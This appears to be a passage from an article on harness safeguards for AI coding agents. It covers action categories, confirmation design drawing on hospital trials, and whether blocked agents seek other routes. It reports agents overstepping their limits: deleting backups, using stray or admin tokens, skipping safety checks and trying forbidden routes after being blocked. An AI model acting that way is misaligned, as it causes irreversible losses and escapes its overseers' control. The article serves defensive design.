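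The study is weaker evidence that writing out a task's limits helps. The rise from 0% to 17.1% when the limits were left out came from 76 hand-picked scenarios. In the larger set, where the scenarios also differed in other ways, the effect for the same model was only 2.6 percentage points.

### Four groups of actions

The cost rule and the incidents suggest sorting actions into four groups. A team can read the table from the top and use the first row that fits an action.

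| Decision | Actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block outright | Deleting backups together with the data, using credentials the task did not supply, switching off safeguards | The loss may be permanent, and few tasks need these actions |
| Allow only through staged rollout | Configuration changes that reach a whole fleet of machines | Reviewers often miss the fault, but stages limit the damage |
| Ask, naming the target and the count | Bulk deletions, changes to the structure of a production database | Users often want these actions, and a person may recognise a wrong target |
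| Allow freely | Reversible work on local files | A stop usually costs more than the mistake would |

The actions to **block outright** include using a stray token and deleting backups along with the data, as the agent at PocketOS did, and skipping a failed safety check, as an agent in Anthropic's incident log did. Blocking such actions does little harm, because a person who needs to take one can do so without the agent.

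Claude Code already blocks some actions this way, such as sending secrets to outsiders, using what Anthropic calls hard denies. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, also deny recursive deletions. That is stricter than the table requires, since an agent can usually rebuild a deleted `build` folder.

The system can enforce these blocks more reliably than the harness. A harness may not detect that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, but a credential without permission to delete backups still protects them.

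An agent should be allowed to make changes like those behind the CrowdStrike and Google Cloud outages **only through a staged rollout**. Asking a person first would probably not have prevented either outage, because the faults depended on details outside the change. Releasing in stages reduces the loss, provided someone notices the fault and stops the rollout.

Agents are especially likely to exceed the necessary scope when they work on shared systems. For example, an agent asked to silence one alert might edit a setting that controls many alerts. In the study by Ji and colleagues, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with at most 37.6% in the other seven areas. The researchers advise treating the infrastructure figure as a trend because few tasks covered that area.

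**For some actions, the agent should ask first, naming the target and the number of objects affected.** That number must include everything each object contains, since a single deletion at Azure DevOps removed 17 production databases. Changes to a database's structure belong in this category because an update that looks routine can drop a table, as in the migration that CAPER blocked.

Small actions that affect other people may also need confirmation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that permissions name people as well as resources, because access to a shared calendar does not give an agent authority to cancel someone else's meeting. The same reasoning applies to canceling a colleague's job on a shared cluster.

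The harness can **allow local work freely**, but it should take a snapshot before any command that could delete or overwrite files. Git cannot restore a file it never recorded, and in Qu and colleagues' folder-tidying task, three of four agents deleted the only copy of the passwords. Changes to a local file that another program acts on, such as Zalando's configuration, belong in the staged rollout row.

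### Designing a confirmation

Some of the best evidence on confirmations comes from hospitals, where clinicians sometimes enter an order for the wrong patient. Like the deletion at GitLab, the order may be normal but have the wrong target.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, compared two confirmation steps in a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One showed the patient's name, gender and age and required a click, and the other required the clinician to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before ordering (Columbia University, *Our Impact*). Compared with no confirmation, the click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and typing the details reduced them by 40%.

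The trial counted orders that a clinician withdrew and soon re-entered for a different patient. An earlier check found that about 76% of such events were real mistakes. This measure misses errors that nobody noticed, which may be the most dangerous.

Typing the details took 6.6 seconds per session in the trial. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that it took 6.2 seconds in a later project, or 4.0 for clinicians who knew the system better. NEJM Journal Watch reports that wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 after the introduction of another confirmation, which had a compulsory 2.5-second wait. Because errors were rare, the short delays added up to 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each error avoided. By the cost rule, that confirmation is worthwhile only if the average wrong order does more harm than losing those 1.5 hours.

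Typing probably helped because clinicians had to think about which patient they meant. Typing a fixed phrase, such as the "delete me" that AWS requires, is slower than a click but does not make the user think about the target, because the phrase is the same for every database. A harness could instead ask what the user expects before showing what it has found. For the PocketOS deletion, the prompt might have looked like this:

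```
The agent wants to delete 1 storage volume.
Contents: a database
Backups that would also be deleted: all those on the volume
Newest copy elsewhere: 3 months old
Type the environment you expect this volume to belong to:
```

The user would presumably have typed "staging". The harness could then have looked up the volume, found that it belonged to production, and refused the request. The harness has to supply these facts because the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

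The most useful confirmation question depends on which kind of mistake is likely. At Atlassian, asking about the environment would not have helped, because both the apps the engineers meant to delete and the sites they deleted were in production. Asking them to confirm the deletion of "883 customer sites and everything in them" would have had a better chance of preventing the mistake, since they expected to delete apps.

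*When Agents Act Unwatched* also recommends showing the user an action's exact effect and the remaining alternatives, grouping low-risk actions, and pausing before the first change with serious consequences. A user who gets a vague prompt has to check the action without the evidence needed to do so.

### Whether people stop reading the prompts

A common objection to confirmations is that people start approving them automatically. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Similarly, hospital clinicians can override more than 90% of medication alerts, and frequent false alarms can turn overriding into a habit, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*.

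Anthropic finds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of requests to run a single action. Plans may be easier to judge, or they may raise questions that users care about. But users can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% figure is not evidence that they would notice a dangerous plan.

The hospital trial is stronger evidence that a confirmation can keep working when people see it often. Clinicians saw it in their ordinary work for about six months, and typing the details still reduced errors overall. The published summary does not show whether the benefit faded during that time.

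Fatigue is therefore a good reason not to ask about routine actions, but a weaker reason to avoid a few specific confirmations. If one call in 1,000 needs a confirmation, an agent that makes 10,000 calls will interrupt its user ten times. Some engineers already save manual approval for certain tasks. One at Nuro usually runs three or four sessions in auto mode at once, but switches to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code, and checks each review before sending it.

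Rare prompts are still not enough for the largest losses, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

### Whether a blocked agent finds another route

The other objection is that a block may only lead the agent to try the same thing another way. Anthropic describes a case where an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped this attempt, which was much more dangerous than the first. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of agents exceeding their authority, one of the conditions that can tempt an agent is a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut.

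A small experiment suggests that such attempts may be uncommon. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) put a gate between three coding agents and a simulated service and switched off the agents' own permission prompts. In some tasks, the service refused the permitted request, but the project's documents described an old route marked "do not use" that would have finished the job. The agent stopped and reported the refusal in all 30 runs of these tasks behind the gate, though in one run it first tried a forbidden route.

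Across all tasks with the gate, an agent tried something forbidden in 5 of 90 runs. All five runs used OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, while Claude Code and Codex made no attempts in 60 runs. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular agent. The gate blocked every attempt, but Dhuri had built the forbidden routes and listed them in advance. A company would have to find such routes in its own systems, and an agent might find one that the company had missed.

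A written rule seemed to make OpenCode less likely to use access tokens it found in the project. Without a rules file, it used one in all five runs. When the file prohibited this, no such token reached the service in five runs, although the gate had to block one attempt. Five runs of each are too few to be sure, but an instruction is easy to add and can reduce the number of attempts the gate has to stop.

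Telling an agent why an action was blocked can also help it correct its mistake. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, tested a guard that checked proposed tool calls and returned specific corrections, such as the name of a missing value. With the guard, the agent passed 30 of the 151 tasks it had previously failed and failed 2 of the 429 it had previously passed. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform. The tasks involved ordinary mistakes in areas such as email and customer service, so the results don't show that agents will respect a ban.

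A block message should therefore give the reason, make clear that the block is deliberate, and name any permitted alternative. The harness should also stop the session after a few refusals. In one of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode sent seven forbidden requests, one with an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate stopped that request because of its destination, so the token might still have worked on a route that was not on the list.
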